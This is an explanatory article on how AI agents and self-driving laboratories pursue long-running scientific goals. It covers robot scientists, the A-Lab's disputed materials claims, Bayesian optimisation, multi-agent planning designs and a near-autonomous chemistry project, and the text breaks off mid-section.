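# How AI agents pursue a scientific goal over months or years

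## What does it mean for an AI agent to pursue a scientific goal for months?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and responding to the results. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. Scientists use agents to read papers, propose hypotheses and write analysis code, and some laboratories let them send instructions to robots that handle chemicals. Each of these jobs is limited in scope, whereas a person who sets out to "find a better battery material" may spend years on it and change the plan many times. Leaving an agent to work on that kind of goal for months raises problems that short jobs do not. In the long projects published so far, people still made important decisions along the way, so much of what anyone claims about unattended research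 is extrapolation.

### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It keeps nothing between one call and the next; the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it a "stateless inference engine". It can also take only a limited amount of text into account at once, a limit called the context window. Developers write software around the model so that it can work on a problem. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

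Suppose a chemist asks an agent why a batch of some compound came out impure. The model writes a request for a literature search. The surrounding software runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input. The model then writes a short program to compare two spectra, the software runs it, the program crashes, and the error message goes back to the model, which writes a corrected version. The model itself only ever reads and writes text. Everything else happens in the scaffold, the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. (Reid and colleagues keep a separate word, "harness", for the part that runs the loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, uses "scaffolding" for all of it, and the simpler usage is enough here.)

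The survey writes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's learned parameters and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of the instructions *p*, the memory *m* with its rules for storing and retrieving, the tools *T*, and control logic *g* such as scheduling or safety limits. The agent's behavior depends on both θ and Σ. During a long project, θ usually stays the same throughout, while *m* grows with every result. The system that picks the hundredth experiment therefore differs slightly from the one that picked the first.

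Developers also train models specifically for this kind of work, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the training process rewards desirable outputs, penalises undesirable ones, and adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Where a computer can check the answer, for instance by running a program against a set of tests, the result of the check determines the reward. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' current skill at planning and using tools to this method.

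In training, an episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward. Training does not directly reward anything that happens after the episode ends. If a developer trains an agent on coding jobs that each finish within an hour, no reward depends on what happens a month later. This leaves open what the agent will aim for when someone gives it a job that lasts a year.

Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "pursue" to describe patterns of behaviour, without making any claim about understanding or intent. In their usage, an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would call planning if a person had produced them.

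### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

Writers on agents use "long-horizon" for at least three quantities, and a system can be high on one and low on another.

Elapsed time is the calendar time a project takes, including waiting. A laboratory robot can run for a long time without a long-term aim. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes conventional laboratory automation, in which a scientist sets up a sequence of processes, the machine executes the steps, and the scientist analyses the results. Such a machine could measure the same plates every hour for six months without anything in its program referring to an outcome beyond the next reading.

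Human working time is how long a task would take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses it to define a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose an agent takes three hours to write and test analysis software that would take a programmer two weeks. On METR's kind of measure, that is a two-week task. The agent and the person can also take about the same time. A typical experiment on the yeast robot that Sparkes and colleagues built ran for four days, and a faster model would not have shortened it because the yeast would have grown at the same rate.

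Goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes are that an agent is aiming for. An agent that spends ten minutes deciding which samples to freeze, because a project in three years may need them, has a short task but a long goal horizon. The opposite case, a long project with a short goal horizon, is probably more relevant to science. For example, an agent could read yesterday's notes each morning and pick the experiment likely to give the most informative result by evening. After a year of this, the record might look like sustained pursuit of a distant goal, even though the agent never chose an experiment for its effects beyond that day.

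These are easy to confuse. A model that can complete tasks that would take a person many hours can't necessarily run unattended for that long, and it doesn't necessarily have goals that extend that far ahead.

### Goals with a score and goals without one

Some scientific goals have a score. If the goal is to maximise the yield of a reaction by changing the temperature, the solvent and the amount of catalyst, an optimisation program can use the yields measured so far to choose the conditions for the next run. An open-ended goal, such as "discover a useful new material", has no fixed list of steps and no single score that measures progress. It does not specify what the material should be useful for or when to give up on a lead.

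The lack of a score makes agents harder to train and their mistakes harder to catch during the work. Reid and colleagues argue that agents do well at software because a computer can verify the output and errors surface quickly, which makes for good training signals. They count long-horizon planning among the areas where agents struggle most, because there is no ground truth to check a plan against and early errors compound over every later step. A research programme is mostly this kind of planning. If an agent chooses a poor family of compounds in the first week, it may get respectable measurements for two months before anything reveals the mistake.

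A score also doesn't show how much people have already decided. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people usually give a predictive model in science the problem, a fixed way of representing inputs and outputs, the training data, and the measure of success. An agent that isn't given these has to supply them itself. It also has to decide when to stop. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes agents that keep working until the goal is achieved, blocked, unsafe, outside their authority or "no longer worth pursuing". A score can establish whether the agent has achieved the goal, but not whether the goal is still worth the money, which experienced scientists disagree about all the time.

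The difference is clearest when a result is unexpected. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied Science* that robotic platforms that optimise a score respond to such a result by adjusting their parameters, and do not revise the hypothesis behind the experiment. Adjusting parameters is often enough to raise a yield, but in open-ended work the unexpected result may itself be the discovery.

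People often turn an open-ended goal into a measurable one. For example, "find a better battery material" becomes "maximise the conductivity of these 400 mixtures", which a machine can work on. The hard part is then choosing the 400 mixtures and choosing conductivity as the measure.

### From Adam to the Chalmers yeast laboratory

Machines that choose their own experiments are older than language models. The best-known early one is Adam, a "robot scientist" that went into service at the end of 2005 to find which genes encode certain enzymes known to be present in baker's yeast. As Sparkes and colleagues describe it, Adam's software looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences to find candidate genes. From a logical model of yeast metabolism, it deduced that a strain lacking a candidate gene should grow differently when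 given a particular nutrient. Robots grew that strain and normal yeast, with and without the nutrient, and the software tested the growth curves statistically. The results could update the model, and the cycle could begin again.

Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Its makers checked three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. They also report one conclusion they consider wrong. Adam had identified a gene as encoding a glutaminase, and tests with 11 nutrients supported this. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern. The gene may have both functions. Adam's model of yeast did not include this kind of regulation, so Adam could not generate the rival explanation, however many experiments its robots ran.

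A second machine, Eve, applied the approach to drug discovery. It used machine learning to decide which compounds to test next, instead of testing them all as a conventional screen would. In this closed loop, the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve, and "AI Scientists", which also form and revise hypotheses, to Adam. He helped build both machines, so he is not a neutral source, but a separate review, *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, gives them much the same place in the field's history.

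Language models later added the ability to read literature and to plan across many kinds of task. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that working instruments and protocols are still needed. It cites a 2025 evaluation in which skill at answering questions about a field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combines the old approach with the new one. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower, senior author King and colleagues (2026) started from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. They used inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit rules from examples, to extract 735 patterns. A regression then linked patterns to measured levels of amino acids in the cells, giving 1,933 candidate hypotheses. After that, the language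 model's agents designed experiments and turned them into instructions that machines could execute, but the model did not generate the hypotheses.

Strains with poor resistance to lithium tend to contain little arginine. The team added arginine to see whether resistance would return, but it did not. They tested nine hypotheses in all, and according to the paper's table, the effect on resistance went in the predicted direction for three. The amount of the compound inside the cells also changed as predicted in only one of those three, where arginine made caffeine more toxic.

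The clearest example of a result guiding the next experiment came after a failed prediction. Glutamate had the opposite effect to the one predicted on yeast under formic acid stress. A regression on the formic acid data then ranked other compounds that might matter. The team chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one it had in stock, and a new experiment showed that it partly protects the cells. Growth rose by about 7% per millimolar, although aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast on their own. Another hypothesis needed no new experiment because the database already held the relevant measurements from an earlier control.

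People prepared stock solutions, carried some plates between machines, moved files between computers that had no network connection, and reviewed proposed experiments for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limitations. That exception is large, since it includes choosing yeast, choosing to study stress resistance, and deciding what form a hypothesis may take. In The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, King calls human scientists essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

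### A test for long-horizon discovery

Zhuang and colleagues say a system demonstrates long-horizon autonomous discovery if it sustains multiple complete cycles over an extended time with minimal human intervention. A complete cycle runs from a hypothesis through experiment design, physical execution and interpretation to a revised hypothesis. The work must stay reproducible and safe, and the system must record where each result came from. It must do all this while instruments drift out of calibration and uncertainty accumulates from one cycle to the next.

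The criterion does not quantify "extended" or "minimal", so two people could disagree about whether the same laboratory meets it. It is more useful for ruling systems out. Many systems that reason well, including some that go from an idea to a finished manuscript, work entirely inside a computer or leave physical experiments to people, so their wrong hypotheses go undetected until someone else tests them. Robotic platforms can run long campaigns, but people set their objectives and parameter ranges beforehand. Zhuang and colleagues find that even when a language model directs the robots, the results are used to finish the current task and do not accumulate into knowledge that shapes the next question.

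They conclude that better models or better robots alone will not close the gap, and that the two need to be designed together. This is an argument in a perspective article that goes on to propose such a design, and Adam does not fit it easily. Adam formed hypotheses and tested them physically in one system nearly two decades ago. It could do so because it worked with only one organism, one type of question and one type of measurement. The Chalmers system has a wider reach, but the paper reports only one round in which a result led to a new hypothesis and a new experiment, and people still carried the plates. Nobody has shown the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis running for a long time on a question broad enough to force changes of direction. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a preprint from August, reaches a similar view. It calls the loop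 "still often anecdotal" and lists reasoning over days to months among the requirements for closing it.

If a laboratory leaves an agent to pursue such a goal for a year, the people responsible need to know whether they can predict what it will do and whether they can oversee it. On the first day they know the model, the instructions and the tools, but the agent's choice of its two-hundredth experiment will depend on results and notes that do not exist yet. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 individual experiments in a day, and the Chalmers database stores every query to the language model and every response. No small team can read all of that as it comes in, so overseers have to decide which parts to check and at which points the agent must stop and wait for them.

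## How is a goal such as "discover a new material" broken into steps?

Before an agent can act on a goal like this, people or the agent itself must turn it into tasks that a computer or robot can carry out. *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026) describes the work as a search in which scientists design candidates from what they know, evaluate them in the lab, learn from the results and repeat. For a particular material, that loop has about nine steps. Much of the difficulty is working out which step to return to when a result is disappointing.

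Suppose the goal is a better solid electrolyte, the layer in a solid-state battery that lets lithium ions cross between the electrodes and blocks electrons. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the US, has automated many of the steps in such a search, though for other inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, trying to make 57 compounds that the researchers had chosen for it.

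### From the goal to a shortlist

The agent starts by defining success. Its users give it a sentence and perhaps a budget, and it has to decide which properties matter and how good they must be. "Better" could mean that ions move faster, that the material costs less, or that it survives contact with lithium metal. Suppose the agent requires a conductivity of at least 1 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature. If every compound that meets this threshold turns out to react with the electrode, the definition was incomplete and the agent has to revise it. The A-Lab's makers made this decision in advance, defining success as a powder in which more than half of the material was the target compound. The campaign did not measure whether the compound was useful.

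The agent then reads papers and databases to choose which known conductors to start from and learn which ideas earlier researchers have ruled out. If a paper already reports a material that meets the target, the agent has to set a more demanding target. What the agent reads also determines what it will later regard as new, which caused the A-Lab's makers a lot of trouble.

Proposing candidates usually means altering something known, such as by swapping one element for a similar one. The agent receives the starting points and decides which alterations to try. Zhiling Zheng, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, has done this for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic "linkers" join metal ions. According to WashU, his team trained language models on about 4,000 linker alterations from the literature. The system filtered candidates by chemical constraints and simulation,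 leaving 10 materials that should harvest water better than the best aluminium-based ones. If an agent's proposals are all small variations on one compound, it probably needs to read more widely.

Calculation takes far fewer resources than synthesis, so the agent filters its list before making anything. It receives the candidates' computed properties and chooses the cut-offs. If nothing passes, it has to relax a cut-off or propose different candidates. Szymanski and colleagues used such a filter to choose the A-Lab's targets. They started with compounds that were listed in the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, but not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. They kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so, dropped radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and removed anything they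 found in two other collections of known materials. That left 432 candidates. Further calculations predicted that 146 of these would be stable in air, and the team picked 57 for which it could readily get the ingredients.

The filter also excluded sulfides because of concerns about handling them. This would matter a lot in an electrolyte search, since some of the best solid conductors of lithium ions are sulfides. An agent working under the A-Lab's rules could search for a year without testing one. Its records would include no failures from this, because the agent would never make the compounds that the filter rejects.

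### From a candidate to a result

*From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, reports that AI has identified millions of structures as stable, but that people had made only several hundred of them. Coley calls this kind of shortfall the "execution gap". He compares today's AI-generated recipes to a classic exercise in which children explain to a robot how to make a sandwich and leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention.

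To plan a synthesis, the agent starts with a formula and chooses the ingredients, temperature and heating time. If it cannot get suitable ingredients, it drops the candidate and returns to the shortlist. The A-Lab used one model to choose ingredients, based on those used for similar materials in 33,343 published procedures, and another to predict a temperature. Each target got up to five recipes. The team then averaged the temperatures for each target so that all its samples could share a furnace.

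The agent has less to decide when making the sample. It receives the recipe, chooses the order of the work, and has to notice when something goes wrong. The A-Lab's robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product, while people refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and handled hardware faults. Faults can also be chemical, as with one target whose phosphate ingredient kept evaporating during heating, which is a reason to revise the recipe.

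When the agent receives a powder to measure, it decides which instruments to use. The A-Lab relied on X-ray diffraction, which produces a scattering pattern whose peak positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. The laboratory in *Autonomous Experiments for Thin Films and Bulk Synthesis* (2025) also has electron microscopy, Raman spectroscopy and optical measurements. An electrolyte search would also require conductivity measurements. If two instruments give conflicting results, the agent should repeat the measurement or make a fresh sample.

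In the interpretation step, the agent draws a conclusion about the material from the measurement. In the A-Lab, a neural network compared the diffraction pattern with simulated patterns for known compounds and for the target, and another program checked the match by fitting. If 40% of a sample is unreacted starting material, a low conductivity reading is weak evidence about the compound itself, and the agent should go back to the synthesis before it rejects the candidate.

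When the agent revises its plan, it uses its interpretation of the results and the record of earlier attempts to decide which earlier step to return to. A poor result could come from a bad sample, a bad recipe, a bad compound, or a family of compounds that can't work, and one experiment is rarely enough to tell which.

The A-Lab's software could revise the recipe but no earlier step. When recipes from the literature failed, an algorithm called ARROWS3 tried the same ingredients at a temperature 300 °C lower to see which intermediate compounds formed. It then looked for ingredients that avoided intermediates with little energy left to drive the final reaction. For the compound CaFe2P2O9, the original route went through two phosphates that left a driving force of 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. A new route left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%. The lab recorded 88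 reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to skip recipes whose outcome it could infer. But the literature recipes produced 30 of the 36 targets that the corrected paper counts as successes, and ARROWS3 produced the other six.

The remaining failures needed changes that the software could not make. Eleven of the 17 involved slow reactions. Longer heating or regrinding might have helped, but the algorithm had neither option. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. After the campaign, they also came to suspect the stability calculation that the filter had used to select La5Mn5O16, because the same kind of calculation gives a badly wrong energy for a well-known related compound.

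### Choosing the next experiment

ARROWS3 works because its makers built chemical knowledge into it. Many self-driving laboratories use a more general method, Bayesian optimisation, which needs only some adjustable settings and a number to maximise. Suppose the agent has chosen one family of electrolytes and wants the mixture with the highest conductivity. It fits a statistical model to the mixtures it has measured so far. For each untested mixture, the model gives a mean, which is the predicted conductivity, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. The agent uses a rule to rank the untested mixtures, the laboratory tests the top-ranked one, and the agent refits the model with the new result.

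A common rule is expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − best so far)]

Here f(x) is the unknown conductivity of mixture x, and E is the average over all the values that the model considers possible, weighted by their probability. The "max(0, …)" counts a disappointing result as zero gain, because the laboratory still has its earlier best mixture. If the model's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average works out as

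EI = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − best) / σ

where φ is the bell curve itself and Φ is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose the best value so far is 1.0. Candidate A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so z is 0 and EI is 0.1 × 0.399, or about 0.04. Candidate B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so z is −0.4 and EI is −0.2 × 0.345 + 0.5 × 0.368, or about 0.12. The laboratory tests B because its EI is higher, even though its predicted mean is below the current best. B is less likely than A to beat that value (34% versus 50%), but its average gain if it does is about 0.33, compared with about 0.08 for A.

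If B comes out at 0.6, the model's predictions for similar mixtures fall and become less uncertain. A neighbour of B might now have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an EI of about 0.003, so A is tested next. The balance between testing uncertain mixtures and refining promising ones shifts automatically as results arrive.

In this standard form, the rule has a goal horizon of one experiment, so it assigns no value to a test that would be useful only for what it makes possible three months later.

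People make many choices before the method can start. The laboratory in *A Modular Approach to Studying Polymer Processing Using a Self-Driving Lab* sprays thin films of a cellulose derivative onto silicon. Within a limit of 20 rounds, Bayesian optimisation found settings that gave the highest iridescence theoretically possible for that combination. People had chosen the polymer, the surface, the adjustable settings, the property to optimise and the limit on rounds, and the optimiser could not suggest a different polymer. In the electrolyte search, someone would also have to decide how much conductivity to give up for a longer life, and when further gains are too small to pay for.

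PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University, deals with a harder search. In work published in *Nature Communications* in May, it uses machine learning to guide the synthesis of nanocrystals that contain several elements (NC State, 2026). The reactions that form these crystals affect one another, so the effect of one setting can depend on the others. PoLARIS runs its experiments in microfluidic equipment, which handles very small volumes of liquid, so a risky experiment like candidate B wastes little material. Milad Abolhasani, one of its developers, told NC State that PoLARIS can find a promising route, explain why it works and then go on producing the material. He called this a "human-AI-robot collaboration". The human part includes choosing nanocrystals as the goal.

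Coley calls even the best autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers" because they can only generate hypotheses that they have the equipment to test. Bayesian optimisation searches within these limits. Changing the limits, for example by moving from oxides to sulfides, is a different kind of decision that depends on how the developers have organised the planning.

### Four ways of organising the planning

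In a fixed pipeline, people decide the order of the steps beforehand and write a rule for each return to an earlier step. For example, if a recipe's yield is 50% or less, the A-Lab tries another recipe, and it stops if none remain. Overseers can read the rules and know roughly what the machine will do next month. But a fixed pipeline is also rigid. One set up to test oxide electrolytes will keep testing oxides despite poor results unless someone has written a rule for giving up on them. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists limited scope and reliance on human-curated rules among the things that held back early self-driving laboratories.

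A central planner is more flexible. One agent holds the overall plan and delegates parts of it to others. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list manager, worker and critic as typical roles in their survey of how agents reason. In an electrolyte search, the manager might ask one worker to survey the literature on halides, another to calculate stabilities, and a critic to look for mistakes. After reading their reports, it might reassign all of them. The manager can also drop a whole family of compounds without a preset rule for doing so. However, if it divides the problem badly, the other agents work on the wrong parts.

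Tree search keeps several partial plans open at once. Each node of the tree is a plan or an attempt, and its branches are the ways to continue. For the electrolyte, the first branches might be oxides, sulfides and halides, with particular compounds further down. In Liu and colleagues' description, an evaluator estimates how promising each node is, and the search looks for the path with the highest total. AI Scientist-v2, a 2025 system from the company Sakana AI that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, uses a tree search over its experiments. An agent using tree search can abandon a bad branch more easily than an agent following a single line of work, because it still has the alternatives. But the search depends heavily on the evaluator, which may have little evidence early in a materials project.

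*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a related system in which an agent explicitly chooses where to resume work. The system saves the code, data, notes and results whenever an agent produces a result to evaluate. When a stretch of work ends, the agent picks either its current state or any saved one, then decides whether to extend or redirect that line of work. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning tasks, the system earned a medal on 70.22% of tasks within 24 hours, 4.92 percentage points above the best earlier report. That score is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of returning to saved states. A laboratory can only partly copy this approach, because it can restore files exactly but can't return a powder to its state before it was heated in a furnace.

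AutoScientists has no central planner. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (*AUTOSCIENTISTS*, May 2026) usually ran it with nine agents, all using the same language model. Three were analysts, which study past results and propose experiments, and the other six ran the experiments. The agents start without teams. Each one reads the task, the best solution so far and a shared forum, then posts proposals and criticises those of others before any agent uses computing time to test them. After several rounds, the last agent to speak writes down which teams will pursue which directions. The teams then work in parallel and record their failures in a list of dead ends that the other teams can read. If a team runs, for example, ten experiments without an improvement, the agents return to discussion and may merge, split or replace teams.

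Gao and colleagues argue that central planning assumes a problem can be divided into stable directions at the start, whereas the productive directions change during long research. They are describing a rival approach to their own system, AutoScientists, and a central planner could divide the work again later. They mainly compare AutoScientists with Autoresearch, a single agent that follows one line of experiments, rather than with a central planner. In tuning the training of a small language model, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took Autoresearch 65. Starting from a solution that AutoScientists had already improved, AutoScientists found seven more improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the lead was smaller and less certain. AutoScientists averaged 74.4% on a scale that ranks entries against human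 submissions, and Autoresearch averaged 66.1%, with standard errors of 6.2 and 7.4 points.

All these tasks ran on computers and had a score, so the agents could quickly tell whether a change had helped. The results do not show which design would suit an electrolyte search, where a test can take days, teams would compete for the same furnace, and a direction may look unpromising only because the samples were bad. Gao and colleagues cite cases in which a group of agents did worse than its best member.

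### Did the A-Lab make new materials?

These designs help little if the interpretation step produces wrong answers. The A-Lab paper first appeared in November 2023 under a bolder title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Chemistry World (2024) reported that the team claimed 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a 71% success rate. Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". He then analysed the data with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

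Leeman and colleagues' most common objection concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. In a compound containing magnesium and nickel, the two metals can occupy fixed, separate positions (an ordered crystal) or be scattered at random over the same positions (a disordered one). Many real compounds are disordered, but the Materials Project lists only ordered structures because disorder is hard to calculate. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that the A-Lab's software had mistaken for the ordered versions on its list.

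Mg3NiO4 was one of the two targets that the researchers obtained by regrinding samples by hand. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra diffraction peak at around 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The atomic spacing also matches that of a simple blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide at that composition, and chemists have studied these blends for years. Five other claimed compounds, all containing lead and antimony, match disordered materials from the 1980s and are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

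Leeman and colleagues examined in detail the 36 samples in which the A-Lab paper claimed that the target made up more than half of the powder. They found no evidence of the predicted ordering in 24. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion. In eight, the structure used for the fit differed from the one predicted, and three compounds were already in the ICSD. Some samples had several of these problems. Their table lists no error for CaFe2P2O9, the A-Lab's best example of learning from a failed recipe, but they still conclude that none of the products was new. They also object to the approach, arguing that anyone who claims a new compound must first check whether known compounds could explain the same data, including the starting materials and simpler combinations of the same elements.

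Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could do "a higher-quality refinement", meaning a better fit to the diffraction data, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the quality of the work, but it doesn't address the complaint that the compounds were already known.

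Szymanski and colleagues responded formally in a January 2026 *Author Correction*, writing that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The new analysis confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The critique also had 36 samples, but this is a coincidence, as the two sets differ. Szymanski and colleagues also changed the wording in the title to "inorganic materials" and noted that earlier researchers had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

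The correction withdraws the broad claim of novelty and four identifications, but the authors stand by the other 36. They now count a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered or a partially disordered version of it. Mg3NiO4 is a success by that rule, though Leeman and colleagues regard the same powder as a known material. Some accounts treat the correction as a full retreat. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) says that the reanalysis showed none of the compounds to be truly novel, and that the episode "culminated" in the correction.

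The dispute over the poor fits is harder for outsiders to judge. Szymanski and colleagues say that for each of the 36, they could fit the data satisfactorily only by including the target. They had the original measurements, but they were checking their own claims. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published plots and do not call their own fits definitive. More X-ray diffraction would not always help. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost identically, so diffraction can barely show whether the two are ordered, and a laboratory would need another technique to find out.

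Even with perfect measurements, chemists could disagree about what counts as new. Salt crystals can contain any proportion of sodium to potassium, and Leeman and colleagues point out that whether crystals with 10% and 20% potassium count as different materials depends on the field and the purpose. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a small substitution can change a crystal's properties dramatically while its structure looks the same. Swapping a little of one element for another in a familiar electrolyte crystal might make it conduct ions far better, which diffraction alone would not reveal. A battery maker would not care much whether the ICSD already had an entry for something similar. The A-Lab stopped work on a target once its software put the yield above 50%, so a wrong identification would have ended the search for that compound.

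## What did AI systems and people each decide in real laboratory projects?

The A-Lab started with a list of 57 compounds that researchers had chosen. Two chemistry projects in 2026 started from much vaguer instructions. In one, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 spent three months looking for a way to improve an important type of reaction, and in the other, Google's Gemini 4 Argon spent a month looking for a new reaction. Both models worked with Maria, a system from the Polish company Molecule.one that combines chemistry software with a robotic laboratory. The companies call both projects "near-autonomous", by which OpenAI means that people still made important decisions throughout.

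Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* says that Maria proposes experiments in response to a prompt, directs the laboratory, analyses the products and recommends the next round. The laboratory works with microlitre volumes, far less than a drop, so it can run many reactions side by side, up to 12,000 a week according to Molecule.one. In the two projects, the language model supplied most of the ideas, and Maria turned them into instructions for the robots.

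### GPT-5.4 and a stubborn reaction

People chose the goal. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that they sent the first prompt on 4 March, asking the system to improve one of several important classes of reaction. These included Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another. Many medicines contain carbon–nitrogen bonds.

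The companies' descriptions of how much the system chose don't quite match. Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, described it in a blog post, *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. By his account, the chemists' prompts asked whether some high-level strategy could usefully improve a named class of reaction, and the goal here was to improve Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. People named the reaction, and GPT-5.4 then chose a problem within it, the coupling of primary sulfonamides with boronic acids, which usually gives little product. (Sulfonamides are a family of molecules found in medicines, including cancer drugs and antimicrobials.) Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says the AI "picked the research area", which is accurate only if the area means sulfonamides rather than Chan–Lam coupling.

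In three phases, the system generated thousands of proposals and ranked them by criteria such as novelty and tractability. After each phase, chemists read a short list of the highest-ranked proposals and wrote a "steering prompt" for the model. After the first, for example, they told it to settle on the range of starting molecules it had proposed.

These prompts changed the direction of the work. The line of thought behind the discovery began with greener solvents and became a question about how the reaction works. It shifted again when the chemists told the model to keep the starting molecules fixed and vary the reaction conditions. GPT-5.4 also dropped some directions itself because the robots would have had trouble dosing the ingredients or the results would have been hard to interpret. Neither company reports a run without steering, so nobody can tell whether the model would have reached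 the same proposal alone.

The chemists then chose four proposals for the laboratory. The most successful (OAI-M1-03) was to add mild oxidants, including TEMPO, to the sulfonamide reaction. Maria worked out the grid of experiments, and people made small corrections. The largest was to rule out the solvent DMSO, which they feared would react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison. People also helped prepare the reagents and gave the final go-ahead.

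After the first cycle of experiments, GPT-5.4 reanalysed the data and proposed a second, more focused cycle. The second cycle showed that a much cheaper related compound, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked nearly as well. The two cycles included 10,080 reactions in total. A chemist running three reactions every day would need about nine years to do as many.

Chemists measure such a reaction by its yield, the amount of product as a percentage of what the starting materials could theoretically give. With the optimised conditions, the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions that yielded more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. This is a real improvement, but the reaction remains poor, since most combinations still did not pass 30%. These figures may understate the yields a chemist would get in practice. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, cautioned in *OpenAI and Molecule.one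 report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026) that measured yields tend to be lower at microlitre scale than in larger reactions.

People then repeated the reaction by hand at ordinary laboratory scale with 14 pairs of starting molecules. The yield rose with TEMPO for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight of them. If TEMPO made no difference and each yield were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise only about 3% of the time. People also wrote the paper, and the team sent its results to outside experts on 4 June.

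The team had asked for a reaction suited to manufacturing, but the result is mainly useful for making small amounts of many molecules in early drug research. OpenAI says the work does not establish that the method would succeed under manufacturing conditions. Byrski considers it a strong starting point for developing a manufacturing process. It's normal for open-ended research to produce something other than its original goal, but someone has to decide whether the result still counts as a success, and in this project people made that decision.

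Experiments disproved one of the other three proposals and supported two, which the team was still analysing in June. Three out of four is a high success rate for new ideas in chemistry, but chemists had picked those four from the top of a list of thousands, so the rate reflects both the model's ideas and the chemists' judgment. OpenAI does not report testing proposals that the system chose without them.

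The robots probably ran for only a small part of the three months. At the capacity Molecule.one advertises, 10,080 reactions would take about six days, so faster robots would not have shortened the project much. The companies don't give a breakdown, but the rest of the time went on generating and reviewing proposals, preparing materials, analysing data, repeating reactions by hand and writing up.

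### Did the model see it coming?

TEMPO is a stable free radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron. Chemists often add it to a reaction to test whether other radicals are involved. TEMPO captures those radicals, so if the reaction slows down or stops, they probably were. Because TEMPO can slow or stop a reaction, it is an odd choice for raising a yield.

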